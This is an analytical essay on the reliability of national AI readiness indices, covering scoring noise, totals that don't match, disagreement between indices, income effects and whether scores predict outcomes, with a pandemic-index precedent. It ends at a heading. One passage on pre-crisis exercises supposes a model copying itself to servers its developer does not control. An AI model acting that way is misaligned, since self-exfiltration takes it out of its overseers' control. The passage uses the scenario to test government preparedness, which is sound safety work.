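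The index uses the arithmetic mean because, according to its methodology, responsible AI is a young field in which most countries have gaps. That is a fair reason if the index is meant to record early progress, but a poor one if it is used to judge safety preparedness, where a zero may be the most important thing to know about a country.

Missing data had a large effect on only a few countries. When the auditors recalculated the index without estimates for the missing figures, Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by ten places or more, and Ukraine, Oman and Hong Kong by at least four. Removing any single indicator made little difference. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the biggest effect, shifting the 135 countries by 34 places in total.

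### Noise in the scoring

Scores can also change when the method stays the same. A language model scored fifteen of the jurisdictions in *The Sentience Readiness Index* at least three times, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.39 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3 and the United Arab Emirates' from 28.5 to 48.2. Both countries' published scores are near the bottom of their range. With its highest score, the Netherlands would rank first instead of 19th.

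France scored 40.45 and Austria 39.25, which puts France in the "partially prepared" tier and Austria in the tier below. If each country's score varies by 4.39 points from run to run, independently of the other's, the gap between them varies by about 6.2 points. Even if France really were 1.2 points better prepared, a new run would put Austria ahead about 42% of the time. The published scores may be steadier than this because people reviewed them after the runs, but nobody has measured whether they are.

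Rost recommends relying on the tiers and treating ranks within them as indicative. That helps with countries in the middle of a tier, but 18 of the 31 jurisdictions are within 4.39 points of a boundary. He lists the United States among the countries that stayed in one tier in every run, although its lowest score was 38.5 and the boundary is 40. A published score range for each country would be more informative than a tier.

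### Totals that don't add up

Some of the index's published totals don't follow from its own category scores. Sweden scores 45 for policy, 20 for institutional engagement, 40 for research, 15 for professional readiness, 25 for public discourse and 55 for adaptive capacity. With the stated weights, these scores give a total of 33.0, but the table lists 36.25.

Fifteen of the 31 totals in the table are off by more than half a point, which is more than rounding the category scores can explain. Rost says that he calculated the totals before rounding those scores, and that this can cause differences of up to about two points. But rounding a score to the nearest whole number changes it by at most half a point, so it can't change a weighted average by more than that. The six category averages in the paper do match the printed scores, which suggests that the problem is in the totals. Perhaps reviewers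 revised the category scores after the totals were calculated.

Most of the differences are small, but a few change a country's rank or tier. With recalculated totals, Sweden falls from 13th to 17th, and Japan overtakes the United States for third place. France scores 39.95 and drops into the same tier as Austria.

### The Oxford Insights correction

Iida and colleagues announced the January 2026 correction in a footnote but did not explain what had gone wrong. Comparing the corrected report with the December figures in Cruz (2025), *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, shows how far some countries moved.

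| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 |

The pillar weights inferred earlier reproduce the Philippines' December total of 57.76 exactly, so the weights apparently stayed the same and the pillar scores changed. Governance rose by exactly 12.5 points, from 70.84 to 83.34, which looks like the correction of one or two specific entries. Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption didn't change, and the other three pillars each rose by between one and two points.

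Georgia's scores changed on the same three pillars, again by between one and two points. Its December scores appear in Trend's *Oxford Insights определил уровень ИИ-готовности Грузии*. The correction of an extreme value could explain the changes. If Oxford Insights scales these indicators against the best and worst countries, one wrong figure at either end would have distorted every country's score.

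With the inferred weights, China's score rose slightly, from 75.55 to about 76.3, but China fell two places because other countries gained more. Fewer than one point separates fourth place from eighth. Scores are just as close in the middle of the table. 24.kg gives Kazakhstan 56.70 points and Uzbekistan 56.11, a difference of 0.59 points and four places.

Governments had already used the earlier figures by the time the correction came out. The Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) announced on 23 December that the country had climbed to 40th. The corrected report ranks it 41st, which hardly matters. The 12-place error in Vietnam's rank could have mattered a good deal to officials who had to explain the result.

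### Real change and changes of method

China ranked 23rd in the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index and 8th in the corrected 2025 edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, including models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that rival Western ones and a 2024 research output equal to that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined.

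But the index also changed. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and covered 188 countries, according to the Tashkent Times, while the 2025 edition had 69 indicators, six pillars and 195 countries. The new weights favour China, which would be 12th if the pillars counted equally. Scoring the 2025 data with the 2024 method would separate the two causes. The difference between that rank and the old one would be real change, and the rest of the rise would come from the new method. Nobody appears to have published this calculation, so the rise of 15 places isn't a measure of China's progress.

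Total scores can't be compared across the two editions either. iAfrica reports that Egypt's score went from 55.6 to 57.5, but the two numbers are on different scales.

Changes in method can also affect consultants' rankings. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* reports that eight economies, including Japan, South Korea and Nigeria, have moved to a more advanced category since Boston Consulting Group's 2024 assessment. The new edition added measures of computing capacity, regulation and domestic AI model development. South Korea is among the world's top five producers of notable models, so it may have moved up partly because the ranking now counts model development, where it was already strong.

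The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which was redesigned after the first edition, handles this better by not comparing total scores between the two. Instead, it matches 14 of its new indicators to old ones and reclassifies the earlier evidence where definitions have changed. It compares only simple facts, such as whether a country has a policy on children's rights in AI and whether that policy is binding. This method can't show how many places a country has climbed, but the changes it does find are much more likely to be real.

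### Stable scores can measure the wrong thing

An index can pass all these tests and still not measure what it is supposed to measure. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, a single underlying factor accounts for 70.7% of the variation in the six categories. Countries that score well in one category tend to score well in the others, so most sets of weights produce nearly the same order. Rost interprets this factor as general readiness, but the language model may instead have been biased in favour of certain countries and scored them higher in every category. The ranks would be equally stable in either case, so changing the weights can't show which explanation is right.

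Recalculation also uses only the measurements that an index already contains, so no set of weights could turn the IMF's index into a measure of safety preparedness.

A good index of safety preparedness might even be less stable than a bad one. One country may have excellent technical staff but no legal power to stop a release, while another has that power but nobody to advise on using it. Both differences matter, so the countries' order would depend heavily on the weights. Index makers could make ranks steadier by dropping the indicators that don't correlate with the rest. In an index mostly of general measures of wealth and good government, those could easily be the safety indicators.

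## How far the indices agree with one another

Low agreement between two readiness indices counts against them only if they are meant to measure the same thing, in which case at least one of them is inaccurate. Indices that measure different things can both be accurate and still disagree, just as a thermometer and a barometer can both work and give unrelated readings.

High agreement can also mislead. Two indices may agree because both mostly reflect how rich a country is, or because they use the same data. If each index averages ten unrelated indicators and the two indices share five of them, their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, whatever the other indicators measure.

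### Seven indices compared

In a November 2025 paper, Levy Yeyati compared five indices: those of Oxford Insights (the 2023 edition), the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise Media, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47. When he added the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33. In the Inter-American Development Bank's March 2026 version of the paper, he repeats both averages and concludes that the indices fundamentally disagree about what AI readiness is.

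He also writes that some rankings correlate "as weakly as flipping a coin", but coin flips would have a correlation of 0. A correlation of 0.47 doesn't mean that two indices agree 47% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of *r* put a random pair of countries in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 66% for a correlation of 0.47 and 61% for 0.33. Chance would give 50%.

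| Indices | Correlation | Country pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 76% |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 | 35% |

The percentages are approximate, especially for Stanford, where the United States is so far ahead that the scores don't resemble a bell curve.

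### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The index with the negative correlation comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, and assesses how well countries protect human rights as AI spreads. According to Puerta Pereira, the first edition covered 19 subjects, including safety and reliability, children's rights and labour protection. For each, researchers looked for government rules, government action and work by nongovernmental groups.

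The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries, with a local expert collecting the evidence in each. The centre's press release, published by the EU-Africa Chamber, gives an average score of about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and the researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

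A country can lead in AI research and investment while protecting rights poorly, so the responsible AI index need not agree with Stanford's. In Levy Yeyati's data, China ranks 2nd of 36 countries on Stanford's index but 32nd of 138 on the responsible AI index. India ranks 4th and 25th respectively, and Estonia 32nd and 6th.

Even two indices of AI governance can rank the same countries very differently. According to China Daily, the Global AI Governance Index, from a Chinese centre, ranks the United States first and China second. The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks them 27th and 42nd. The Chinese centre's report puts balanced growth and sharing AI's benefits globally alongside managing risks, which is a different idea of good governance from one based on human rights.

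Levy Yeyati says the responsible AI index has weak correlations "across the board", but his appendix contradicts this. The index's score for responsible AI governance correlates strongly with Oxford Insights' governance score (0.79) and the IMF's score for regulation and ethics (0.78).

The two lowest correlations in the table also seem inconsistent with the appendix. Stanford's infrastructure score correlates at 0.37 with the responsible AI index's capacity score, and its education score correlates at 0.28 with that index's score for non-state groups, yet the totals correlate at −0.44. For Tortoise and OECD Going Digital, the correlations for the four matched pairs of sub-scores range from 0.25 to 0.49, but the totals are almost uncorrelated. This is mathematically possible because the totals include other components, but it could also be a spreadsheet error. The function he used pairs numbers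 by position, so it would give a wrong result if the two columns listed countries in different orders. Until someone repeats the calculation, these two figures are weak evidence that the indices contradict each other.

### Why correlations can be low without a contradiction

Some indices measure how much AI activity a country has, and others measure how favourable its conditions are. Puerta Pereira's lists of indicators show that Stanford's index counts totals, such as AI papers, notable models and private investment. The IMF's index mostly uses rates, such as internet users per 100 people. A large country with modest average conditions can therefore score well on Stanford's index and badly on the IMF's, and both results can be right.

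Levy Yeyati anticipates this objection and compares only the sub-scores for innovation and research, whose average correlation is 0.58 across six indices. He takes this as a sign that the indices disagree even about similar things. But the sub-scores are less similar than their names. The IMF's innovation score includes tariffs and the free movement of capital, which Stanford's research score does not, and the correlation between the two is 0.02. Stanford's and Tortoise's research scores, which are both largely about AI research and models, have a correlation of 0.86.

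Shared data may also explain much of the closest agreement, a correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices. Both use measures of government effectiveness, online public services, internet access, mobile subscriptions and research spending. The correlation shows that the two indices largely measure the same thing, but it isn't independent evidence that either measures readiness for AI.

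The choice of countries also affects how closely the indices agree. Stanford covers 36 countries, AGILE 40 and OECD Going Digital 44, and most of the poorest countries are missing from all three. Leaving them out tends to lower correlations, because two indices are more likely to agree on the order of Denmark and Chad than on the order of Denmark and Finland. A correlation of 0.70 across the whole world should fall to about 0.44 in a group of countries whose scores on one index are half as spread out. Levy Yeyati averages correlations from samples of 36 and 170 countries, which makes the indices look more contradictory than they would if he compared all of them on the same broad sample. He acknowledges that differences in coverage, timing and data sources may account for part of the low agreement.

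### What the rank spreads show

Levy Yeyati also calculates each country's rank spread, the difference between its best and worst rank across the indices. The number after each index is how many countries he says it ranks. (The IMF itself counts 174 economies.)

| Index | India | China | Estonia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (36) | 4 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| AGILE (40) | 34 | 1 | – | 2 |
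| OECD Going Digital (44) | 25 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Tortoise (83) | 10 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 25 | 32 | 6 | 5 |
| Oxford Insights (183) | 45 | 23 | 21 | 1 |
| IMF (191) | 65 | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| **Spread** | **61** | **31** | **30** | **4** |

The spreads compare ranks on lists of very different lengths. India's spread of 61 is the gap between 4th in Stanford's index and 65th in the IMF's, but 65th of 191 is still in the top 35%. Stanford's index and AGILE disagree more sharply about India, though their ranks are only 30 places apart, because AGILE ranks it 34th of 40, near the bottom.

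China's spread of 31 mostly reflects the lists' different lengths, since China is in the top quarter of all seven. Estonia's spread remains large after adjusting for length, because Estonia is near the bottom of Stanford's list and near the top of most others. Stanford's index uses national totals, so one would expect a small country to rank low on it even if it is well run.

The United States has a spread of only 4 because Levy Yeyati used the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, where the country ranked 5th. Using the redesigned second edition, where it ranked 27th, would raise the spread to 26.

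### How closely scores follow income

If readiness scores mostly track wealth, a government can learn little from them that it couldn't learn from its national accounts. Levy Yeyati reports correlations between income and the innovation sub-scores of six indices, ranging from 0.01 for Stanford to 0.70 for the IMF and AGILE. He cites them as evidence that the link with income per head is "mostly rather weak" and that higher income isn't necessarily a precondition for AI readiness, but three of the six correlations are 0.59 or higher, which is not weak.

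His regressions, which use the total scores, give a different answer. He estimates each country's score from the logarithm of its income per head and whether it is in Latin America and the Caribbean. In six of the seven indices, richer countries score significantly higher. On average, a country with twice the income per head scores about 4.9 points higher on the Oxford Insights index, 4.7 on the IMF's and 5.6 on the responsible AI index. Income and region together explain 43% of the variation in IMF scores, 39% for Oxford Insights and 36% for responsible AI, but only 3% for Stanford. The Stanford exception makes sense because national totals depend heavily on population.

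Exposure to automation, which is different from readiness, also rises with income. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 work tasks could feasibly be automated in each of 124 economies. The share of tasks that could be automated tends to be larger in richer countries, but it is highest in China, an upper-middle-income country, at 61.6%.

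Latin American and Caribbean countries score lower than their income would predict, by 9 points on the Oxford Insights index and nearly 13 on responsible AI. Levy Yeyati attributes much of this gap to indices that overlook the region's strengths, such as Uruguay's digital public services. The regressions can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the region really is behind, and he accepts that biased measures don't explain all of the gap.

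### Countries that score above the prediction

Economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are, predicts the IMF's scores even more closely. Mandon (2025) found in *Beyond the AI Divide* that the two share 79% of their variation across 125 countries.

Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of the IMF's scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the most reliable, and countries with more revolutions and coups scored lower. The 1960 measures predate AI policy, so these links must reflect long-standing advantages that also help a country adopt AI.

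He fits a line that predicts a country's IMF score from its economic complexity, and focuses mainly on countries that score above both the line and a minimum for their income group, which is 0.7 for high-income countries. Ten high-income countries qualify, including Singapore, Denmark and the Netherlands, as do 14 poorer ones, including China, India and Rwanda. The United States scores well above 0.7 but does not qualify because its complex economy already predicts a high score.

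In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon interprets scores above the fitted line as "the fingerprints of deliberate policy choices". Such scores are useful for finding comparable countries worth studying. A Rwandan minister, for example, can learn more from Ghana than from Singapore. But many other things could also lift a country above the line, such as favourable answers in the business surveys behind much of the IMF's index, or strengths in services that export data largely miss. Some countries will always be above a fitted line, even if no government has done anything about AI.

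Mandon's post also calls regulation and ethics the top driver of this success at every income level, and cites the Responsible AI Offices in Ghana and Rwanda. But the IMF's score for regulation and ethics doesn't measure AI offices or AI law, so a high score mainly reflects a capable and accountable state. And in the upper-middle-income countries that beat the prediction, digital infrastructure contributes more to the overall score (28.8%) than regulation and ethics does (24.5%).

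Mandon's list of successful countries might also change with another index. The IMF's and Oxford Insights' scores have a correlation of 0.93, so about 14% of the variation in one isn't shared with the other. The list depends on the 21% of variation in the IMF's scores that economic complexity doesn't explain, so in the worst case, most of what puts a country above the line could be specific to the IMF's index. Repeating the analysis with Oxford Insights' scores would show which countries stay on the list.

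Complexity and readiness are less closely correlated among middle-income countries. When Mandon weights countries by population, the correlation is 0.84 for the full sample and 0.67 for 69 middle-income countries. He suggests that policy has more independent influence in middle-income countries. That may be true, but correlations also tend to be lower when the range of countries is narrower. The narrower range can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation is 0.83 among 43 low- and lower-middle-income countries.

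### A general readiness factor

Psychologists use the term "general factor" when people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Countries show a similar pattern. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, for example, a single factor explains 70.7% of the variation. If the index's six categories were unrelated, the largest factor would explain about a sixth, or somewhat more in a sample of only 31 jurisdictions. A figure of 70.7% is roughly what one would get if every pair of categories had a correlation of 0.65.

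Wealth is part of this factor. High-income jurisdictions average 37 points on sentience readiness, compared with 25 for upper-middle-income and 22 for lower-middle-income jurisdictions. Bias in the language model that provided the first scores could explain some of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because the IMF's index uses no such model and is also closely correlated with national development.

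Indices for a single region show the same overlap. *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own* predicts the scores of 17 countries in the Latin American AI Index from four other indices, which cover innovation, AI readiness, communications technology and digital government. Together, the four explain 95% of the variation in scores. Four random variables would explain about 25% in a sample this small, so chance can't account for the result. But the four indices overlap so much that the study can't reliably separate their effects.

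A strong general factor is less of a problem for adoption readiness, because money, skilled people and a competent civil service help a country use AI. Safety preparedness also benefits from them, but it requires specific decisions that wealth doesn't guarantee. When Zeng and colleagues looked for government strategies on existential risk, they found none in any of 40 countries, rich or poor. If a new safety index had a correlation of 0.9 with the IMF's, we should suspect that the new index mostly measured general capacity.

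### The Netherlands

The Netherlands ranked 7th of 188 countries in Oxford Insights' 2024 edition but 19th of 31 jurisdictions on Rost's sentience readiness index. Rost uses this difference as evidence that his index measures something distinct from general AI readiness. The Netherlands also ranks 5th on the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI and is one of the ten high-income countries that Mandon finds did better than predicted.

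He is probably right in part. The Netherlands scores 65 for research and 70 for adaptive capacity, which both overlap with ordinary readiness, but only 8 for institutional engagement with AI sentience. A country can have excellent universities and a flexible government without any organisation working on whether AI systems can suffer.

The Dutch score for policy is harder to explain. It is 15, the same as Turkey's, while the nine other European Union members in the index score between 35 and 45. All ten are subject to the EU's AI Act, but national policies differ, and the Dutch government may have done less than its neighbours. A policy score of 35 would raise the Dutch total by four points and put the Netherlands 13th, removing half of the 12-place difference.

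The language model's scores for the Netherlands also varied so much between runs that the highest would put the country first. With that score, the country's ranks on the two indices would no longer be evidence that the indices measure different things.

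## Whether readiness scores predict outcomes

A readiness score is a kind of forecast. If Denmark scores higher than Peru, Denmark should cope better with advanced AI. An index has predictive validity if such forecasts tend to come true. Testing this requires measuring the outcome separately from the score, and preferably later.

No severe AI crisis has yet hit many countries at once, so nobody can check whether the countries that look best prepared for one would do better. Predictions of adoption are easier to test because companies now publish figures on how much people in each country use AI.

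### Readiness and measured AI use

The IMF describes its index as a measure of preparedness to adopt AI, so comparing it with actual use is a fair test. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest data on use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in 147 economies. The estimates start with the share of Windows users who visit services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, then adjust for how many people have a computer and how much web traffic comes from phones.

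The world average was 15%, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with about 59% each. By March 2026, the United Arab Emirates had reached 70.1% and Singapore 63.4%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

Richer countries use AI more. The rank correlation between Microsoft's estimates of AI use and income per head is 0.83. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) associates 1% more income per head with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person.

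The IMF's scores also have a correlation of about 0.9 with income. Even if they contained no information about AI use beyond what income already provides, they would still have a correlation of roughly 0.75 with Microsoft's figures (0.90 × 0.83). A study that reported a correlation of 0.75 might therefore seem to strongly support the index while showing only that rich countries score well.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated how exposed 141 countries are to AI from the jobs people do there. Exposure alone explained 77% of the variation in Anthropic's usage data, 81% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's. But when they added it to a model that already included national income and the share of white-collar workers, it explained at most another 0.1 percentage points. Although exposure isn't readiness, a readiness index should also have to explain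 variation in outcomes beyond what those two variables explain.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the full IMF or Oxford Insights score predicts outcomes. Fan and Nguyen (2026) came closest in an IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*. They used Claude conversations from 86 countries between August 2025 and February 2026, estimated how many working hours each conversation saved, and valued those hours at local wages. They then tested whether the IMF's 2023 score for regulation and ethics predicted this value as a share of GDP.

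A readiness score higher by a tenth of the scale predicted AI use worth about 0.22 percentage points more of GDP, with income, internet use, the size of the service sector and a few other factors held constant. Adding the score to a model with income and official language raised the share of variation explained from 31% to 40%. The result also held in a larger sample of 115 countries, in which some missing wage and employment data were filled in from similar countries.

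Fan and Nguyen's result is better evidence for the benefits of good government in general than for those of AI policy, because their score contains no measure of AI law. They nevertheless call the score "AI regulatory readiness" and conclude that policy environments prepared for AI help countries benefit from it.

The score might also stand in for another part of the index. It correlates at 0.96 with the total, and the study left out the other three dimensions because they overlap too much with income. The study reports that digital infrastructure can also predict the value of AI use. With so much overlap, a regression can't reliably separate the effects of better networks and better government.

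Garg and colleagues compared the IMF's score with their own measure of how much work AI could automate. The correlation was 0.90, or 0.42 after they controlled for income. This doesn't show that the IMF's score predicts AI use, because their measure of automatable work was slightly negatively correlated with Claude use per person after they controlled for income, internet access and region.

A country's AI use can differ a lot from what its readiness score predicts. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the United States an IMF score of 0.771 and France 0.698, yet Misra and colleagues estimate that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 40.9% in France. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure doesn't by itself produce wide use.

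Microsoft's estimates also have weaknesses. Where few people agree to share their data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues blend the national figure with the world average, which would, if anything, make French use look lower. The adjustment for computer ownership is a more serious problem for testing indices. If 30% of computer users in each of two countries use AI, but the second country's adjustment factor is half the first's, its estimate will be about half as large. An index that rewards digital infrastructure will therefore match these estimates partly because Microsoft used similar data to make them.

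Infrastructure matters for AI adoption. Only 12% of working-age Zambians use AI, but 34% of those with internet access do. Across the 15 economies with the least internet access, 23% of connected people use AI, compared with 20% of connected people elsewhere. It therefore makes sense for an adoption index to count internet connections, even if they do little to predict who will use AI once online.

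### The Global Health Security Index

The closest precedent for testing safety preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in late 2019, shortly before COVID-19 spread worldwide. It was built much like today's AI indices, with 34 indicators in six categories and evidence from public sources. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

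Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 OECD countries with their pandemic responses as of 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks.

| Country | Index rank (of 195) | Index score | Deaths per million | Performance rank (of 36) |
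|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 259.5 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495.2 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326.2 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 3.8 | 2 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5.1 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 5 |

The rank correlation was −0.41, so countries with higher readiness scores tended to perform worse. If the index and performance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 1.3% of the time.

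Some of the data were poor. The recovery rate was 124% in New Zealand and under 1% in Norway, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, which must reflect how those countries kept records. Testing is also an odd measure of success, since it is part of the response. But these problems don't explain the result, because recalculating the correlation from the paper's ranks for deaths alone gives −0.40.

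Abbey and colleagues suggest that the index missed the quality of political leadership. New Zealand's government acted early and decisively, while others hesitated to close borders and businesses. Abbey and colleagues also point out that the index's makers relied on published information and did not consult the officials who would run an emergency response, which could have hidden serious weaknesses.

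The proposed fix, giving more weight to preventing outbreaks and detecting them early, is less convincing. The United States ranked first in the world in both categories, scoring 98.2 out of 100 for detection, so the extra weight would have kept it at the top.

Other studies also found little predictive value. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, from 2020, tested the index alongside the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts and a country's own officials assess its health security together. The two sets of scores correlated closely with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths per million (0.31 and 0.37). Both correlations with deaths were positive, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths.

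### Corrected deaths and later dates

A country that is good at detecting disease also identifies more of the resulting deaths. Suppose an epidemic kills 100 people per million in one country, which identifies 90% of the deaths, and 200 per million in another, which identifies 30%. The official figures will be 90 and 60 per million, so the first country will appear to have done worse even though its death rate was half as high.

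*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* links the COVID-19 deaths missing from official counts to countries' detection scores in the Global Health Security Index (GHSI). Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would normally be expected, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone tested the people who died. In *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) collected the data to calculate it for 103 countries and territories.

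Age matters as well, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that higher scores were associated with lower mortality after they corrected deaths for age and under-reporting.

A 2024 analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows the effect of each correction. It compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding pre-pandemic income constant.

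| How deaths were counted | Difference in death rate for 10 more index points | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The corrections reverse the direction of the estimate, although even the final estimate barely counts as evidence of a link. It is also an average, so it doesn't reliably predict the outcome in any one country. The United States scored 29.5 points higher than New Zealand, which by this estimate would imply a death rate about 27% lower. In mid-May 2020, its reported death rate was about 60 times New Zealand's. The estimate and the reported rates use different measures of deaths, but no plausible correction could close a gap that large.

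The date when outcomes are measured can also reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths, as expected, with a correlation of −0.55.

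The 2024 analysis found the strongest link early on. After 100 days, deaths were 16% lower for every additional 10 points in a country's score. This seems to contradict Goldschmidt, but the 2024 analysis corrected the death figures and counted days from each country's first reported case. On any given date in spring 2020, countries with busy airports had probably had the virus longer, and many of them scored well.

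The studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Abbey and colleagues asked which rich countries had suffered least by one early date, according to official figures. Ledesma and colleagues asked whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people after allowing for differences in age and record-keeping. The second question is a better test of whether preparedness helps, but the first is closer to how most people read a ranking, and the ranking badly misled them about the United States and the United Kingdom.

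A more recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), compares deaths from 2020 to 2024 with the index's 2021 edition, treating those scores as a stable feature that countries had before the pandemic. By 2021, however, the people scoring countries had already seen how those countries were coping, so the scores don't count as a forecast.

### What carries over to AI

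A country may not use the capacity it has. The index correctly counted American laboratories and disease experts, but those scores didn't measure whether politicians would act on the experts' advice. Similarly, an AI safety institute may find a dangerous flaw in a model and report it the same day, but a minister may then take three weeks to decide whether to act, for fear of upsetting the company that made it.

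Choosing an outcome will be at least as difficult for AI. AI incident counts, the obvious outcome for testing a safety index, tend to be higher where people use AI more and report its failures, which is also a weakness of their use in the safety index by Zeng and colleagues. Testing an index against raw counts could therefore make good preparation look harmful, as the early COVID-19 studies did.

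AI readiness scores may be harder to test against outcomes than pandemic readiness scores. During COVID-19, researchers could compare deaths across nearly 200 countries facing roughly the same virus. An AI disaster might instead begin at one company and affect only a few countries. If it affected three, an index with no predictive value would still have a one-in-six chance of ranking them correctly. A study needs about 85 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

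Countries' results might not be independent. New Zealand could close its borders to COVID-19, but a small country may have no way to protect itself from a dangerous AI system released by a company abroad. What happened to it would depend mainly on safeguards in the company's home country. A disaster that harmed all countries equally would leave no differences for a national index to predict. There would also be no outcome to study if good safeguards prevented the disaster.

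AI also changes faster than the virus did. Laboratories and hospitals were still useful against new variants, but safeguards that suit today's AI may not suit far more capable systems. So even if readiness scores predicted how well institutions handled past AI incidents, that would be weak evidence that they would do so for the next one.

### Tests before a crisis

Governments could run the same emergency exercise in many countries and compare the results with readiness scores published beforehand. This would give them some evidence about whether the scores predict outcomes, without having to wait for a disaster.

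In one scenario, a company might report that a widely used model has copied itself to servers the company doesn't control. Judges who didn't know the countries' scores would record how long each country's responsible agency took to learn of the problem, establish who could order a shutdown and get that order to the right companies. They could also check whether the order was lawful and would have worked. If countries with high scores did no better than those with low scores, the index would have failed an important and inexpensive test.

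One exercise wouldn't be enough to test whether an index predicts performance, because results depend partly on luck, such as whether the one official who understands the system is away. If luck accounts for half the variance in results, an index with a true correlation of 0.6 with performance would have a correlation of only about 0.42 (0.6 × √0.5) with the results of one exercise. Averaging results over several exercises would reduce the effect of luck.

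Real incidents can also provide evidence, if researchers measure response time from when the fault began. Suppose one government takes three weeks to notice a faulty AI system and a day to fix it, while another notices at once and takes two days to fix it. If researchers count only from when each government noticed, the first looks twice as fast, even though its fault lasted about 11 times as long.

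The 2020 study of the two health assessments avoided this by using the same start date for every country. It counted the days from 31 December 2019 to each country's first confirmed case and accounted for how likely the virus was to arrive from China. Similarly, when a flaw in a popular model affects many countries on the same day, researchers could count the hours until each government warned its hospitals or banks, and account for how widely people there used the model.

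Anyone testing whether a readiness index predicts outcomes should say in advance which result would count against the index. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of AI adoption, did this for its own measure. It measured how much of each country's work people could hand over to AI agents, and this had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude use across 101 countries. The paper also preregistered a prediction that use would lag further behind this potential in middle-income countries than in rich ones. It found no such difference and reported that the prediction had failed. It warns that the correlation may be too high, because Anthropic's models rated the work and Anthropic supplied the usage data.

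A good test would also check whether the index predicts response times better than income per head does.

These tests would show more about routine competence than about judgement in a catastrophe. A government that fixes a chatbot that leaks data within an hour may still hesitate to switch off a system its banks depend on. Exercises could partly test this judgement by having ministers make the decision themselves while the central bank tells them by phone what a shutdown would cost.

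## How governments and index makers can distort a score

A number usually becomes a less reliable measure once people have a reason to push it up. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

Suppose that, before anyone ranks countries on AI safety, most governments with a written plan for AI incidents also have trained staff, because they wrote the plan for the staff to use. Counting plans is then an easy way to find prepared governments. When an index awards points for plans, governments without trained staff write them too, and a plan becomes a much weaker sign that anyone could carry it out.

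### The cheapest points

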